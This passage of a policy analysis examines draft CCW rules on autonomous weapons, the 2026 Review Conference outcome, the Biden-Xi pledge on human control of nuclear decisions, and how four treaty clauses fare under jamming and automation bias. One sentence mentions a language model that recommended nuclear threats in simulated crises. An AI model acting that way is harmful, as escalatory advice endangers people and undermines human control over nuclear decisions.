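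| No use of weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or cannot comply with the law | Mainly technical | Conditional | More weapons become lawful |
| No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Technical | Conditional | More weapons become lawful |
| No attacks on civilians | Principled | Categorical | None |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Mainly technical | Conditional | Less control may be enough |
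| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Technical | Conditional | Governments can justify looser limits |
| A way to deactivate the weapon, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Technical | Conditional | Easier to meet |
| Testing, and measures against bias | Technical | Conditional | Easier to meet |
| Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" | Principled | Categorical | None |

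None of these clauses would prohibit an autonomous weapon that worked well enough to comply with existing law. Of the two categorical clauses, one prohibits attacks on civilians, which are already illegal with any weapon, and the other assigns responsibility for attacks without banning any weapon.

The draft gave a practical reason for its seemingly principled clause on human control. Control was needed "to ensure" that the weapons complied with international law. If a machine complied better without a person, a government could argue that the reason for control had disappeared. That argument would be harder to make if the draft had required human control for its own sake.

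By July 2026 the draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. It set no figures, and a weapon's targeting functions only had to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. Negotiators had removed the rule restricting targets to objects that are military by nature and had not included a ban on targeting people. The ICRC asked them to add both, but still thought the draft good enough to start negotiations.

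The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, but several governments regretted what had been given up to reach agreement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed missing subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, both of which the December draft had covered. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on human control and any reference to ethical considerations. The report still included human control, but Italy's delegate described it as control that people exercise "directly or indirectly".

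The report did settle a definition, which the United States called a significant advance. According to the United Nations, before the experts adopted it, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the definition covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. A drone that can choose its own targets would count as autonomous even if its manufacturer sold it as remotely piloted. By contrast, the protocol on blinding lasers covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind.

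In den Bosch also distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets. If an officer identifies a particular column of tanks and sends a weapon to attack it, a person has chosen the group. The definition covers a weapon told to attack any tank it finds, because the weapon then selects the targets itself.

Governments accepted the text partly because it bound them to little. Türkiye stated that even clauses containing "must" only reflected each state's existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. By September 2026, more than 70 states considered the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states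 now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### The November decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. In 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution had called on the convention's members to complete it "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. But major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the conference from authorising negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also led to some formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

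The experts now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Jurist reported that governments will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Neither of the main opponents argued that autonomous weapons were already reliable enough to need no rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. In September its delegate had asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies, and for governments to exchange information about their practice, partly because the technology was changing fast. Rapid change could justify a flexible rule, but it could also justify postponing any rule for as long as the technology keeps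 advancing.

Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It has also argued that governments must balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests. In September its delegate added that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, judged by the standards of humanitarian law. Arkin made the same argument about performance, but he supported a moratorium until robots were ready, while Russia used the expected benefits as a reason to oppose new restrictions.

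Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. Supporters argued mainly that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Austria also wanted a common rule because differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and it insisted that humans always remain in control. The argument about legal gaps does not depend on how often machines make errors, although better machines could make some gaps matter less.

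The campaign Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as including states that were only open to negotiating a treaty. The 98 states do not necessarily agree on what a treaty should prohibit. The count also had no formal effect, because any of the convention's 128 parties could block a decision.

Some governments want a text that does not condemn the technology. India asked in September that any framework avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies". In Price's account of chemical weapons, stigma was one of the main things that kept armies from using gas. A treaty drafted to avoid stigma would have to rely more on its legal terms and on governments' interest in complying.

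### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have already accepted one nearly categorical limit on military AI, though only as a political commitment. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement set no error rate below which a machine could make that decision, so it passes the improvement test.

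Britain, France and the United States had made a broader pledge in a 2022 joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year contained a similar commitment. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, and China's agreement in Lima met part of that request.

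Biden and Xi did not give a reason, and more than one would fit. A technical reason is the risk of false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. A more principled reason is that a decision that could kill millions of people should belong to a leader who can answer for it. Leaders also have a selfish reason to agree, because few would want to hand their most important power to a computer.

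The pledges' wording leaves open how far software may shape a decision that a person makes. Suppose software detects a launch, estimates a 97% chance that it is real, recommends one of three responses and gives the president six minutes to choose. The Lima statement appears to permit this because a person makes the decision. Yet the president cannot independently check the 97% estimate, and the software has already narrowed the responses to three. The 2022 pledge might cover the software's part because it mentions "informing" a decision, but it does not define which actions are critical. Neither pledge clearly prevents officials from consulting the kind of language model that recommended nuclear threats in simulated crises.

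The Lima statement is not a treaty, so a successor can repeat, reinterpret or ignore the commitment without breaking the law. Biden left office two months after the statement. It contains no definitions, inspections or procedure for leaving. Inspections would be difficult because neither side would willingly show the other its nuclear command software. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would turn part of the American commitment into law, but it could not bind China.

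The pledge was probably easy to make because neither government was known to want what it ruled out. But a government could want automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could strike back if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts a small crew still had to authorise the launch, but a government that feared losing the crew as well would have a reason to automate that step. Its fear would be about survival, so it would remain whether or not the software became more accurate.

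### Four clauses under pressure

A comparison of four simple clauses shows how differently the limits in these proposals can fail. Suppose a treaty on armed drones contained one of the following:

- a five-year moratorium on all autonomous drones
- an error threshold, which prohibits any autonomous drone that makes wrongful strikes in more than 1% of its attacks
- a ban on autonomous drones that target people
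- a required human decision, under which a person must approve each target.

The table applies three events to each clause.

| Clause | Machines outperform soldiers | A rival deploys first | The enemy jams communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year moratorium | Binds until it expires, but is hard to renew | Parties leave or refuse to renew | Still binds, but piloted drones stop working |
| Error threshold | Permits any drone that passes | Governments weaken or waive the test | The tested error rate may no longer apply |
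| Ban on targeting people | Still binds, perhaps at a cost in lives | Parties may leave | Still binds, but violations are harder to see |
| Required human decision | Still binds, but approval may become a formality | Armies shorten the time for each decision | The drone breaks off, or someone approves its targets in advance |

If soldiers made wrongful strikes in 2% of their attacks and the new drones in 0.5%, the threshold would permit the drones immediately. The moratorium would delay them until the end of its fifth year, and it would end then even if they still made wrongful strikes in 5% of attacks, because it expires on a fixed date, as the 1899 ban on balloon bombs did. Under the ban on targeting people, soldiers would continue to make 20 wrongful strikes in every 1,000 attacks, 15 more than the drones would make. The ban's supporters would have to defend those extra 15, either on principle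 or by showing that the drones would cause more harm elsewhere, for instance if police or armed groups used them.

None of the clauses can stop a rival outside the treaty from deploying first. Under the moratorium and the ban on targeting people, a threatened government has the same choice Finland and Lithuania had, to keep the rule or leave the treaty. A reliability threshold can be weakened less visibly. The government can test its drones on easy ground, count doubtful strikes as correct, or suspend the standard, as the Pentagon did with cluster munitions. If the treaty requires a human decision, the government can stay in and make its officers decide faster.

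**The enemy jams communications.** Jamming has little effect on the moratorium's wording, but it makes remotely piloted drones useless and so increases demand for autonomous ones. A drone that made wrongful strikes in 0.5% of its tests might do so in 3% of attacks once it has lost satellite navigation and updates on where civilians have moved. The army would then exceed the threshold for wrongful strikes without knowing it, because the jamming would also stop the drone from reporting its mistakes. A ban on targeting people would still apply, but with no operator watching, investigators might be unable to tell whether a drone had aimed at a lorry or at the people unloading it.

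Jamming makes the requirement for a human decision the hardest limit to keep. If a drone must break off its attack whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a transmitter, so an army will want to approve targets before launch. In Geneva, in den Bosch distinguished between an officer who picks out a particular column of tanks, which is still a real decision about that column, and one who approves "all tanks in the valley", which leaves the choice to the machine. Even in the first case, civilians may reach the column before the drone does. Türkiye has already stated its understanding that the text allows autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand, so governments may disagree about when advance approval becomes delegation to the machine.

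Approval can also become a formality even when the link works. Suppose software proposes 180 targets an hour. An officer who spends five minutes on each can review 12 an hour, so the army needs 15 officers to review them all. If it assigns only one, that officer has 20 seconds per target, about as long as the source in the +972 report said he usually spent. Both arrangements satisfy a clause that requires only approval, because a person approves every strike.

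Human review weakens as the machines improve, because a reviewer who has seen 2,000 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. The December draft asked governments to reduce this tendency, known as automation bias, "as much as possible". A treaty could go further and require governments to give reviewers a minimum time per target, independent information and the authority to refuse. But a minimum time is another threshold, and governments would press to lower it as the software improved. The records also wouldn't show whether the control was real, because the log would look the same whether an officer who approved all 180 targets had checked every one or none.
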